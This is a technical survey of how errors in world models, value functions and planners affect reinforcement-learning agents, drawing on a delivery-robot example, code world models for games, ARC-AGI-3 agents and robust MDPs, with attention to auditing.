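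Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, starts runs from a wide spread of states and mixes only a small share of each new policy into the old one. With high probability, every update then improves the average value over those starting states if the new policy's actions are better on average. Replacing the old policy entirely gives the same guarantee only if the new policy chooses a better action in every state. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* notes, however, that the method has lacked a version that uses function approximation and keeps its guarantee at each step.

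### Can an agent learn values this accurate?

Singh and Yee acknowledged in 1994 that few results showed learning algorithms would reach a small error ε. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Du, Kakade and colleagues prove that in some problems no algorithm can do so with a reasonable amount of data, even when a good approximation exists.

Du and colleagues describe each state-action pair by d numbers called features, and the agent estimates Q as a weighted sum of them, as the last layer of a neural network does. They assume that for every policy, some choice of weights gives Q to within δ for every such pair, so the agent only has to find the right weights.

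Their hard case is a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each of H levels. One leaf has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. Without clues, the agent has to try a large share of the leaves, and their number doubles with every level. Each state also has a random feature vector of length 1. In enough dimensions, these vectors are almost perpendicular. If the weights equal the vector of the rewarded leaf, the weighted sum is 1 for that leaf and within δ of 0 for every other. So the features can represent the values well, although they contain no information about where the reward is. With 50 levels there are more than 500 trillion leaves, and about 27,000 features are enough for δ = 0.1.

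Even full knowledge of the transitions doesn't help, because the agent still doesn't know which leaf has the reward. The result also applies to neural networks, since weighted sums are a special case of them.

The result doesn't contradict Singh and Yee. An agent with the right weights could act greedily and go straight to the reward. But the theorem means we can't infer that the error is small just because a good approximation exists. For example, showing that a network could represent the optimal Q-function to within 0.1 doesn't show that the trained network does.

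Approximate features can still be useful. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that an agent can learn from relatively few trials if it accepts a loss of about √d times the approximation error ε, where d is the number of features. Suppose an agent must make a single choice among any number of actions, and 100 features predict each action's reward to within 0.001. By testing about 630 well-chosen actions, the agent can find one within about 0.03 of the best. For long tasks with discount factor γ, the paper's bound on the loss is of order ε√d/(1 − γ)². With the same features and the robot's discount factor, the bound is around 100, which is the whole range of possible values, so the guarantee is of little use there.

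Du and colleagues also prove this hardness bound for models whose transition probabilities are each within δ of a weighted sum of features. In a large table, these small errors can add up to a lot of misplaced probability. Efficient algorithms exist when the total misplaced probability is small, and this total is how the simulation lemma measures model error. The result for policies is worse, because learning can take exponentially many trials even if the features represent the optimal policy perfectly. An agent that can watch an expert avoids this difficulty, since imitating the expert's choices takes only a moderate number of examples.

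It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Du and colleagues argue that their example isn't contrived, since almost any set of features makes the tree hard. But the tree is extreme because it has only one reward and no hint of it along the way, whereas a delivery robot gets a reward at every step.

### Comparing the bounds

| What is approximate | What ε measures | Loss at most | What must be exact |
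|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Misplaced probability per prediction | 2γε/(1 − γ)² | Rewards and planning |
| Q-function | Error in the final values | 2ε/(1 − γ) | Choice of the highest-rated action |
| V-function with lookahead | Error in the final values | 2γε/(1 − γ) | Model, rewards and choice of action |
| Value or policy iteration | New error in each round | 2γε/(1 − γ)² | Lookahead at each step |

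The bounds for a finished value function contain one fewer horizon factor than those for a model, partly because the errors are measured in different units. A probability can be wrong by at most 1, while a value can be wrong by as much as 1/(1 − γ). If we measure the Q error as a share of that range, its bound also contains the horizon squared. The robot's thresholds are similar too. Its choice changes when both Q-values are off by 0.22 percent of their range, or when both breakdown probabilities are off by 0.28 percentage points. However, test runs show breakdown frequencies directly, while the optimal Q-function describes a policy that perhaps nobody has found yet.

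Checking a model by its values can also mislead. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári show that a model can have nearly the right optimal value function and still produce a poor policy. Suppose the robot's model puts the breakdown probability at 0.003775 for Fast and 0.002 for Slow. The model then gives the correct optimal value for a working robot, 72.8. But in the model, always choosing Fast achieves that value, so the planner picks the wrong policy and loses 22.5.

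Many controllers contain both kinds of error, because they plan a fixed number of steps ahead in a model and use a learned value function for everything after that. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) bounds the loss for this design. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, planning 100 steps ahead instead of one cuts the bound's multiplier on the value error from 198 to about 1.2, but raises its multiplier on the model error from about 10,000 to 16,000. The best planning horizon therefore depends on the size of both errors, and Bhardwaj and colleagues note that in practice engineers usually know neither.

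## Can one kind of error be turned into the other?

Some controllers have separate model and value errors, but sometimes the two are the same error described in different terms. If they were always the same, asking a developer where the approximation is would be pointless.

### Linear values and linear models

*An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* (Parr, Li and colleagues, 2008) proves such an equivalence for value functions that are weighted sums of features, the kind that Du and colleagues analyze. Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy and k features describe each state. A developer can estimate the policy's value function with or without a model.

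Without a model, the developer looks for weights that stay the same when we apply Bellman's equation to the estimated values and fit the result as closely as possible with the same features. Linear temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the weights after every step the agent takes, is designed to find these weights.

With a model, the developer first fits a vector r that predicts the reward from the current features and a matrix F that predicts the average features of the next state, both by least squares. Solving Bellman's equation exactly in this small model gives the weights

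w = r + γFw, so w = (I − γF)⁻¹r,

where I is the identity matrix. Parr and colleagues substitute the least-squares formulas for r and F and get exactly the weights of the model-free method. An approximate value function for the real world is therefore the exact value function of an approximate model.

That model can be very wrong. Suppose a delivery has two stages. The robot earns nothing for driving to the customer and 1 for handing over the parcel, which ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two stages are worth 0.99 and 1. Let the only feature be this value. At both stages, the fitted model predicts a reward of about 0.5 and a next feature of about 0.5. The true rewards are 0 and 1, and the true next features are 1 and 0. Yet solving the model gives the correct values, 0.99 and 1, because the errors cancel. Parr and colleagues show that the amount by which the values violate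 Bellman's equation is always the model's reward error plus γ times its feature error, weighted by w, so the total can be small even when both parts are large.

The equivalence has limits. The matrix F predicts averages of features, not probabilities of states, and its predictions can grow so fast that the model has no finite solution. The theorem also applies only to a fixed policy. An algorithm that keeps improving its policy solves a new linear model in every round, and Parr and colleagues note that the algorithm may never settle on a single policy.

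### One value for many states

State aggregation is a simple special case. The developer sorts the states into groups and gives every state in a group the same value. Suppose the warehouse floor is dry on 90 percent of steps and wet on the rest, at random. A Slow robot never breaks on a dry floor and breaks with probability 0.01 on a wet one, so its average probability of breaking is still 0.001 per step. The true values are 72.9 on a dry floor and 72.1 on a wet one, so a single value of 72.8 would be off by at most 0.7.

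Value iteration doesn't necessarily find that number. If it averages the two floors with equal weights, it arrives at 53.5, which is the exact value of a model in which a working robot breaks with probability 0.005. With weights of 90 and 10 percent, it arrives at 72.8.

*Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) derives bounds on lost reward that show the benefit of weighting each state by how often a suitable policy visits it in the long run. Van Roy's earlier paper, *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, shows that taking the weights from the resulting policy leads to the same solutions as TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning. But the weights depend on the policy and the policy depends on the weights, so nobody can look them up in advance.

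We can describe the shortfall of 19.3 as a value error or a model error. Describing it as a model error is more useful to an auditor, who can check a breakdown probability of 0.005 against trial records but has no record of the correct value.

### Models that are right only about value

In the two-stage delivery, a model with wrong rewards and wrong predictions still produced exact values. A model is value equivalent to the world if one step of Bellman's equation gives the same result in both for a chosen set of policies and value functions, even if the model is wrong about everything else. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári's bound uses a similar idea, since it depends only on whether the model correctly predicts the average of its own V̂*.

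This is an advantage for planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment, and a model that ignores irrelevant detail can be smaller and easier to learn.

It can be a serious defect for auditing. Suppose one in ten of the robot's breakdowns happens because it hits a person. The robot earns 0 after any breakdown, so a model that leaves out collisions still gives every policy its correct value, and no test of those values would reveal the omission. But a robot that always travels Slow has a 0.95 percent chance of hitting someone within 100 steps, while in the model this chance is zero.

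The developer can fix this by adding a cost for collisions and requiring the model to predict that cost correctly too. But someone has to name the property before the developer fits the model. If an auditor later asks about blocked fire exits, the model may be useless again. A model that predicts the full next state is harder to learn, but it lets auditors check properties that nobody named in advance.

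### Recovering a model from a policy

The conversion can also start from a policy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned a model of the world. For such agents, this contradicts Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an agent can act intelligently without learning a model because the world is its own best model.

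Their theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

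|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method resembles offering someone a series of bets. Each query gives the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and its actions show which it pursues. For example, the agent might have to make 100 Fast trips and break down either at most r times or more than r times. The value of r at which its choice switches indicates the breakdown probability. The method needs no access to the agent's internal workings, so it would work on a company's private model.

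Our robot violates one of the theorem's assumptions because it can never get from broken back to working. The theorem therefore does not cover irreversible harm, which safety claims are often about. Suppose instead that a mechanic repairs the robot after each breakdown, and that the agent achieves goals of up to 100 subgoals with δ = 0.1. The error in the breakdown probability is then at most 0.015 for Fast, whose true probability is 0.01, and at most 0.0047 for Slow, whose true probability is 0.001. Each bound equals the standard error from watching about 45 trials of that action. To guarantee Slow's probability to within 0.0001, the agent would have to handle goals with about 222,000 subgoals.

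Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the relative error can be very large for rare transitions, and that an imperfect agent may not have to learn them at all. Unfortunately, most accidents are rare transitions. They also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, its policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more data could achieve longer goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. The error fell this way even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The result is encouraging, but the average error over all transitions can be small even when the error in the one that matters is large.

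The theorem covers only fully observed worlds. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to less general agents.

Richens and colleagues suggest that people could use recovered models to check the safety of agents whose environments they don't understand. But the guarantee requires knowing δ, and to verify δ, an auditor would have to know how often the best possible agent succeeds, which already requires a good model of the world. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it.

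### Which is simplest to represent?

If a model, a policy and a value function can each contain information about the others, a developer might choose to approximate whichever is simplest. Several papers argue that the model is usually the simplest. This argument also supports Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world without acting in it.

Dong, Luo and colleagues (2020) give an early example in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. As Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) describe it in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. A graph of the transition function consists of a few straight lines, but approximating the optimal Q-function takes exponentially many. Zhu and colleagues object that this covers a very special class of problems,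 and that counting straight lines doesn't apply to functions in general.

They count logic gates instead. Their simplest example is a row of n lights. At each step, the agent flips two lights, and it earns a reward whenever all the lights are off. A circuit whose depth stays constant and whose size grows only polynomially with n can compute the effect of any action. The optimal value is harder to compute because it depends on whether the number of lit lights is odd or even. Flipping two lights never changes this, so the agent can reach the reward only if the number is even. A classic theorem shows that no such circuit can compute whether the number is odd or even. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar gap for a broader class of problems, in which the value depends on how many bits differ from a target.

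The optimal policy in the lights example is still simple, since the agent turns off two lit lights at a time. So a hard value function doesn't imply a hard policy.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the broader class doesn't show a gap for neural networks, because a network with a fixed number of layers can count bits. They construct problems with a larger gap. In one, the state contains a logical formula, and the agent sets its variables to true or false one at a time. It earns 1 if the finished assignment makes the formula true, or 0.5 if it gives up at the start. Each step is easy to describe, but the first decision requires knowing whether any assignment works. This problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Under standard complexity-theory assumptions,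 no polynomial-size network with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can represent the optimal policy or value function.

In another of their problems, the agent evaluates a logic circuit gate by gate and earns a reward if the output is 1. The policy is easy to compute, because the agent only has to pick a gate whose inputs are ready. But the value at the start depends on the final output, which a network with a fixed number of layers can't compute under similar assumptions. Feng and Zhong conclude that the model may be the easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the value function.

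Both papers also report experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to walk or balance. Zhu and colleagues trained agents in five environments, then trained small networks to reproduce the transitions, the rewards and the agents' Q-functions. In every environment, the networks had much larger relative errors on the Q-functions than on the transitions and rewards. The Q-function errors were still larger when they estimated the Q-values from simulated runs instead of using the agents' estimates. Feng and Zhong added policies to the comparison. In four environments, for every network and dataset size they tried, the error was largest for the value function, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the transitions and rewards.

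These measurements don't show which approximation is safer. The "optimal" functions came from trained agents that may not be optimal, and the errors are averages over the states those agents visit. A planner with a learned model may visit other states. Predicting the next state may also be easy because a simulated body hardly moves in one time step.

The theoretical results show only that some worlds have simple models and complicated policies, and the reverse also occurs. In a crowded warehouse, predicting where people will walk may be hopeless, even though "always travel Slow" is a good policy. A simple model can also be hard to solve. In the formula problem, an exact planner would have to solve the NP-complete problem. If it can't, the approximation moves from the policy network into the planner and becomes solver error.

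### How far ahead to plan

Developers can choose how much a controller relies on each approximation by setting H, the number of steps it plans with its model before using the learned value function. A larger H makes the controller rely more on the model and less on the value function.

The delivery robot shows both dangers. Suppose its model is exact but its value function outputs 0 for every state. This amounts to stopping value iteration early, so the robot again must plan at least 31 steps ahead to choose Slow. Now suppose the value function is exact, but the model puts the breakdown probability at 0.009 for Fast and 0.006 for Slow. The robot chooses Slow if it plans at most 18 steps ahead. With a longer horizon, the model's exaggerated risk for Slow makes a working robot seem less valuable, and protecting it no longer seems worth the lost reward. The robot then always travels Fast and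 loses 22.5.

With exactly known rewards between 0 and 1, the bound by Bhardwaj and colleagues simplifies to

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ^H) × [γHε/(1 − γ) + γ^H × v],

where ε is the largest misplaced probability in the model and v is the largest error in the value function. For H = 1, this is the sum of the basic bounds for the two errors. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.0001 and v = 0.1, the formula gives the following limits.

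| Steps planned | From model error | From value error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The total is smallest at about 40 steps. If the model error is ten times larger, the best horizon falls to 14 steps. These numbers aren't design advice, because the formula overestimates the loss at long horizons. Its model term grows without limit as H increases, but an agent that plans far enough ahead is effectively solving its model exactly, and the simulation lemma limits its loss to 2.0. That is lower than any total in the table, so the bounds don't show that stopping at 40 steps is better than planning much further.

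*Suboptimality Analysis of Receding-Horizon Quadratic Control With Unknown Linear Systems* (Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter, 2026) reaches a different conclusion for linear systems with quadratic costs. Each extra planning step shrinks the error of the final value function by a constant factor, but the model adds a new error. As the horizon grows, the combined error tends to move steadily from the value function's error toward a limit set by the model. If the value function's error is below that limit, the error bound is usually lowest at a horizon of one step. Otherwise, it is usually lowest as the horizon goes to infinity.

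Their simulations mostly agree. They gave 25 controllers slightly wrong models of random systems with ten state variables and two inputs. Most performed best with either a one-step or a long horizon, and a few did slightly better with two or three steps. Performance changed little once the horizon exceeded five steps, the number these controllers needed to steer the system to any state.

A developer can also combine many horizons instead of choosing one. Bhardwaj and colleagues compute a blended estimate at every step of the plan:

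blended Q = (1 − λ) × learned Q + λ × (cost now + γ × blended Q at the next step).

With λ = 0 the agent uses only the learned values, and with λ = 1 it plans the full horizon in the model. In one test, a controller had to swing up a pole attached to a cart, using a model in which both masses were half their true values. With 64-step planning, the controller performed poorly when λ was 0.95 or higher, and performance also began to drop when λ was below 0.6. Between these values, combining the model with learned values worked better than planning in the wrong model alone. When the model was much less accurate, learning either stalled or diverged, and a purely model-free method worked better.

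## Does exact planning exploit the model's mistakes?

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan can rank highest because it is good or because the model overestimates it. The planner is therefore more likely to pick an overestimated plan than if it chose at random, and the likelihood grows as it compares more plans.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose the delivery robot can take its usual route, which the engineer knows is worth 72.8, or one of 20 untested shortcuts, each actually worth 50. The model's estimate for each shortcut is independently 80 with probability 0.1 and 46.7 with probability 0.9, so it is right on average. With only one shortcut, the planner would choose wrongly 10 percent of the time. With 20, it chooses wrongly whenever at least one estimate is 80, which has probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. The robot then takes a shortcut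 estimated at 80 and gets 50.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest estimate is, on average, at least the true value of the best plan, and the planner can't pick a plan worth more than that. Its prediction for the chosen plan is therefore either too high or exactly right on average. In the example, the planner predicts 79.1 on average and gets 52.8.

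Model exploitation occurs when a planner chooses actions that look good only because its world model is wrong about them. A low average error doesn't rule it out. When the number of shortcuts rises from one to 20, the expected loss rises from 2.3 to 20.0, even though each shortcut's estimate is still off by 6 on average. A planner that compared only five of the 20 shortcuts would choose wrongly 41 percent of the time. Solver error can therefore partly hide model error, and more computing time can make the agent worse.

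The curse is weaker when the errors are related. If the model overestimated either all 20 shortcuts or none of them, the planner would be wrong only 10 percent of the time. The curse also affects agents without a world model, since an agent that acts greedily on learned Q-values picks the highest of several uncertain estimates.

### Rules written as code

Games are useful for measuring the effects of model errors because the true rules exist as a program that can check moves and determine results. In a code world model, a language model writes the rules of an environment as a program, and a search algorithm plans in that program. An auditor can read this program line by line, unlike the weights of a neural network.

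In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) tested this method on ten two-player games, four of which they invented so that the language model could not already know them. For each game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules in plain English and the records of five matches. It then wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, computes the next state and determines the result. The program had to reproduce every recorded move. When it failed on one, Gemini received the error and revised the program, up to about 500 times.

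The agent then chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from the current position and runs more simulations of moves that have done well. Tree search only approaches exact planning as the number of simulations grows. Lehrach and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per move, so their agent had solver error as well as model error.

The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same language model that supplied the code world model. As the opponent, it acted as the policy, choosing moves directly with the same rules and records. The code world model did as well or better in nine of the ten games.

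Many of these wins were forfeits, because the players did not get a list of legal moves and lost if they tried an illegal one. Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon, 189 of 200 in a chess variant and almost all in gin rummy. But the code world model also won when Gemini played legally. It won all 200 games of Connect Four, only three of them by forfeit, and 182 of 200 in a larger version of tic-tac-toe with no forfeits.

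The exception was Hand of war, an invented card game. The agent using the code world model won 68 games against Gemini and lost 118, 50 of them by forfeit. It even lost more often than it won against a player that chose legal moves at random, although its program predicted about 98 percent of test transitions correctly. In gin rummy, the program still got more than a fifth of test transitions wrong after 500 revisions. The agent beat Gemini there only because Gemini forfeited. Against the same search algorithm with the true rules, the agent forfeited 94 percent of its games.

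The most puzzling case is backgammon, where the program predicted 99.9 percent of test transitions correctly but lost 92 to 93 percent of its games against search with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two as similarly good, which their results table contradicts, and they don't explain the losses. The cause could be a small error in an important rule or something outside the model.

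They also trained neural network policies inside the code world models. In games where both players see everything, search in the same model almost always beat the trained network. But in Hand of war and a bargaining game, the network beat search. So searching an imperfect model at every move isn't always the best way to use it.

### One missing rule

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, accept a program as verified if it runs and respects declared invariants on a set of test inputs. When a small language model wrote the programs, all of them passed these tests, but none was exactly right.

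Comparing a program with recorded transitions is a stricter test, but *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that a program can match every transition and still lose. The study uses the chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues, in which players on a five-by-five board try to capture the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Without this rule, such a game would be a draw.

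The tie-break decided only 76 of 3,000 games between random players, or 2.5 percent. Random players usually lose a general early. Games between search players last longer, and 28 to 43 percent of them reached the limit, depending on the measurement.

The main experiment used a hand-written program that matched the true game except that it lacked the tie-break. Such a program is 100 percent accurate on any sample of games that the tie-break didn't decide. It was right about at least 98 percent of the states that the search visited. In 2,400 games against a player with the same search and the true rules, a player using the program scored 40.4 percent, counting draws as half a win. When both players had the true rules, the score was 49.5 percent. The missing rule therefore lowered the score by 9.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.5 to 11.7.

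Without the tie-break, a planner may exploit the model's mistake by accepting a position with fewer pieces near the limit, which the program counts as a draw when it is really a loss. It may also give up an extra piece that would have won the game. The experiment doesn't separate these errors, but the first matters more for safety because it is how a planner ends up choosing a harmful plan.

Programs written by a language model did even worse. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 programs from rules that omitted the tie-break, and the nine that passed the test scored 34.5 percent. None of those nine had a sample containing a game decided by the tie-break. The test caught the omission in all ten programs whose samples did contain one, so the danger was a sample without such a game.

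The probability of that is easy to calculate. If a rule affects a random game with probability r, called its rarity, one game misses the rule with probability 1 − r, and N independent games all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. The expected harm is therefore

expected harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N.

When the rule comes up in 2.5 percent of random games and missing it worsens play by 9.1 percentage points, 20 test games have a 60 percent chance of never showing the rule, and the expected harm is 5.5 points. With 100 test games, the chance of missing it falls to 8 percent and the expected harm to 0.7 points. A 95 percent chance of seeing the rule at least once requires 119 games. If the rule came up in only one random game in 10,000, the same chance would require about 30,000 games.

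This formula averages over all possible test samples. For a program that has already passed without the rule, the loss is the full 9.1 points. The formula also assumes that the program gets every rule in its sample right, and it requires the rule's rarity, which is unknown for a rule nobody has thought of.

The loss in play from using the flawed program is at most the probability that, during a game, the search queries the program about something it gets wrong. This is because two games played with the same random numbers, one with the true rules and one with the flawed program, are identical until the first such query. The probability includes queries about positions that arise only in the search, so checking the positions that occur on the board isn't enough.

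This gap between passing tests and playing well appears only where good play leads to states that random play rarely reaches. In Connect Four, by contrast, every rule that Aguilar Martín found to strongly affect skilled play also came up in at least 12 percent of random games, so 40 test games would almost certainly catch an error in any one of them. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked a program in all 5,478 reachable states and found no error that could affect play. Most useful agents, though, probably need to reach states that random behavior rarely reaches. Driving at random, for example, would almost never deliver a parcel.

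### Testing where the planner goes

If random tests miss the states that matter, an obvious remedy is to test the states a good planner visits. Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon to show how much difference this can make.

Each of the two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1. The players take turns, and each must make eight safe moves. Which move is safe depends on the player's type and how many moves they have made, and any other move loses at once. Players who know their own type always survive. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type, which can be worked out from a single observed move. If both guess correctly, the game is a draw.

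The flawed program infers the opponent's type correctly until the final round, where it reverses the answer. Two random players both reach that round with probability (1/2)^16, or about once in 65,000 games. In 2,000 random test games, the program made no errors in 8,156 checks. It then lost all 1,200 games against a player with the correct program.

Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with one played by the same kind of planner using the true rules. That game reached the final round, and the error showed up as four mismatches in 8,190 checks.

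Beacon is artificial, but the same reasoning gives a bound that an auditor could use in larger problems. Suppose the auditor draws N test games after the program is finished. If more than a share ε of such games would reveal an error, the chance that the program passes all N is below e^(−εN). So if it does pass them all, then with 95 percent confidence, at most about 3/N of such games would reveal an error. For 2,000 random games, that is 0.15 percent. If each test game instead had an even chance of being a random game or an expert game, the bound for expert games would be 0.3 percent. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the game, but it doesn't hold if the developer used the same test games to write the program.

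It also covers only the kind of play that the auditor tested, and a planner with a flawed model may visit states that an expert would avoid. Testing the deployed planner covers those states, but the flaw can also keep the planner away from states that would reveal it. Testing with both expert play and the planner's own play is safer than using either alone.

A test can also miss errors because it never runs the relevant part of the program. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote a program for a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the center square, working from instructions that didn't say which square was hidden. The program predicted every tested transition correctly, but its description of what a player could see was right only 2 percent of the time.

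The greatest obstacle outside games is the need for something to check the model against. Aguilar Martín could check any position against the true rules. The delivery robot's model can be fully checked only in the real warehouse, so testing it where the planner would send the robot means sending the robot there.

### Completing the rules

When a test reveals that something is missing, the developer has to correct the model. Aguilar Martín first tried using examples of the tie-break, which didn't work. Given 54 real transitions that the tie-break rule had decided, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini got stuck at 95.9 percent accuracy and never wrote the rule. Artificial positions that could not occur in play gave worse results, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 0.4 percent.

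One possible explanation was that the error messages had been too short to show the correct results. Aguilar Martín fixed them and ran the test 12 more times, but no program included the tie-break. In nine runs, the language model corrected everything except the tie-break. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet noticed the mismatches but concluded that a draw at the limit already matched the written rules.

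Adding the missing sentence to the rules solved the problem. All 20 programs that GPT-5.4 mini wrote from the complete rules passed the test, and they scored 47.1 percent, close to the fair baseline. Writing down a known rule is therefore far more reliable than leaving the language model to infer it. But a person has to find the rule first. If the sample contains no examples of it, this is unavoidable, because programs with and without the rule fit the data equally well and no learning method can tell them apart. If the sample does contain examples, the failure is specific to these language models, and Aguilar Martín acknowledges that stronger ones may succeed.

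### Stopping when the prediction fails

Stronger agents can infer whole sets of rules by playing. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. The agent sees a colored grid and has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is. The score, at most 100, depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. The games are deterministic, so one wrong prediction proves the model wrong.

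*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) uses this. A coding agent, a language model that can edit and run programs, writes a Python model of the game and checks that it reproduces everything observed so far. A separate program carries out the agent's plan one action at a time, compares each new grid with the prediction, and stops at the first difference. The agent is then supposed to correct the model before continuing. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.

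A follow-up study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), compared four versions of the agent. The first kept only a written description of the game. The second added an executable model, the third also added prompts to simplify the model, and the fourth also added tools for verifying it against past observations.

| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | Executable model | With simplification | With verification |
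|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring an executable model improved the score in only one of the four settings. The version with verification scored highest in all four, sometimes narrowly, and used about two to three times as much compute as the version with only a description. Each figure comes from a single run, and the verified version also received templates and other tools, so verification may not explain all of its advantage. The study doesn't measure the value of stopping at a mismatch, because the prompts no longer mentioned the program that does this.

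*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared the accuracy of the models with the agent's score. When the system automatically repaired the model after every failed prediction, the model matched 88.1 percent of transitions and the agent scored 83.1. When the agent decided when to request a model, the model matched only 16.2 percent of transitions, but the agent scored 88.5. An agent without an executable model scored 79.1. Each version ran once, and the score gap between the first two could easily be due to the choice of games. The automatically repaired model was also usable before only about half of the actions. The result shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful.

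In one game, for example, the agent had an accurate model of how the pieces moved, but it had never seen a level end and had to guess the goal. It guessed several goals, found long plans that reached them in the model, and took 314 actions without completing a level. The bounds on errors in transition probabilities assume the rewards are known, but here the agent had the reward wrong.

In another game, stopping to repair the model worked as intended. The model predicted that a patrolling enemy would move out of the player's way, but the enemy exploded on contact. The agent added this behavior to the model, checked the model against 168 past transitions and found a 12-action route, which it followed to the end of the level.

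Lehmann and colleagues later repeated the comparison with newer language models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Every version scored at least 98.7 on average, with or without an executable model. The language models may have seen these public games in training, so the scores could be lower on new games. The GPT-6.2 agents still used fewer actions when they had an executable model. The updated system also lets the agent commit to several actions at once and interrupts them if a prediction fails.

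Replanning without correcting the model is much less useful. The agents built by Lehrach and colleagues and by Aguilar Martín replanned before every move, but they always used the same program as their model, so they kept repeating its mistakes. Other remedies change what the planner maximizes, for example to the result under the worst model that fits the data or the average result over many models.

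Stopping at a mismatch also suits ARC-AGI-3 better than the delivery robot. Failing a level in the benchmark uses up some actions and requires a restart, but the robot's first clear sign that Fast is dangerous may be a permanent breakdown. Even a breakdown would be only weak evidence against the engineer's model, which gave one a 9.5 percent chance of happening within 100 steps.

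## Can a guarantee cover every model that fits the data?

An engineer who doubts a model can instead consider every model that fits the data and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. If one of these models is correct, the policy will perform at least as well in reality as its calculated worst case.

The collection of models is called an uncertainty set, and an MDP with such a set in place of exact transition probabilities is called a robust MDP. In *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) trace the framework to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The most common kind of robust MDP is the interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit.

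### The worst case for the robot

Suppose trials have narrowed the delivery robot's breakdown probability to between 0.001 and 0.012 for Fast and between 0.0005 and 0.002 for Slow. Planning now resembles a game. After the robot picks an action, an imaginary opponent called nature picks the least favorable probability that the limits allow. Bellman's equation gains a minimum:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [reward + γ × average of V under P],

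where U(s, a) contains the allowed next-state distributions for action a in state s.

A broken robot earns nothing, so nature always picks the highest breakdown probability. The worst-case values are

always Slow: 0.8 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.998) = 66.8,

always Fast: 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.988) = 45.7.

The planner chooses Slow and guarantees a value of at least 66.8. It also guarantees that the chance of a breakdown within 100 steps is at most 1 − 0.998^100, or 18.1 percent. The true value is 72.8 and the true chance of a breakdown is 9.5 percent, so both guarantees hold. By contrast, the engineer who assumed that Fast was as safe as Slow predicted a value of 91.0 for a policy whose true value is 50.3.

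In this example, the same model is worst for both reward and breakdowns. In general, the model that minimizes reward may not be the one that maximizes harm, so an auditor needs a separate worst-case calculation for harm.

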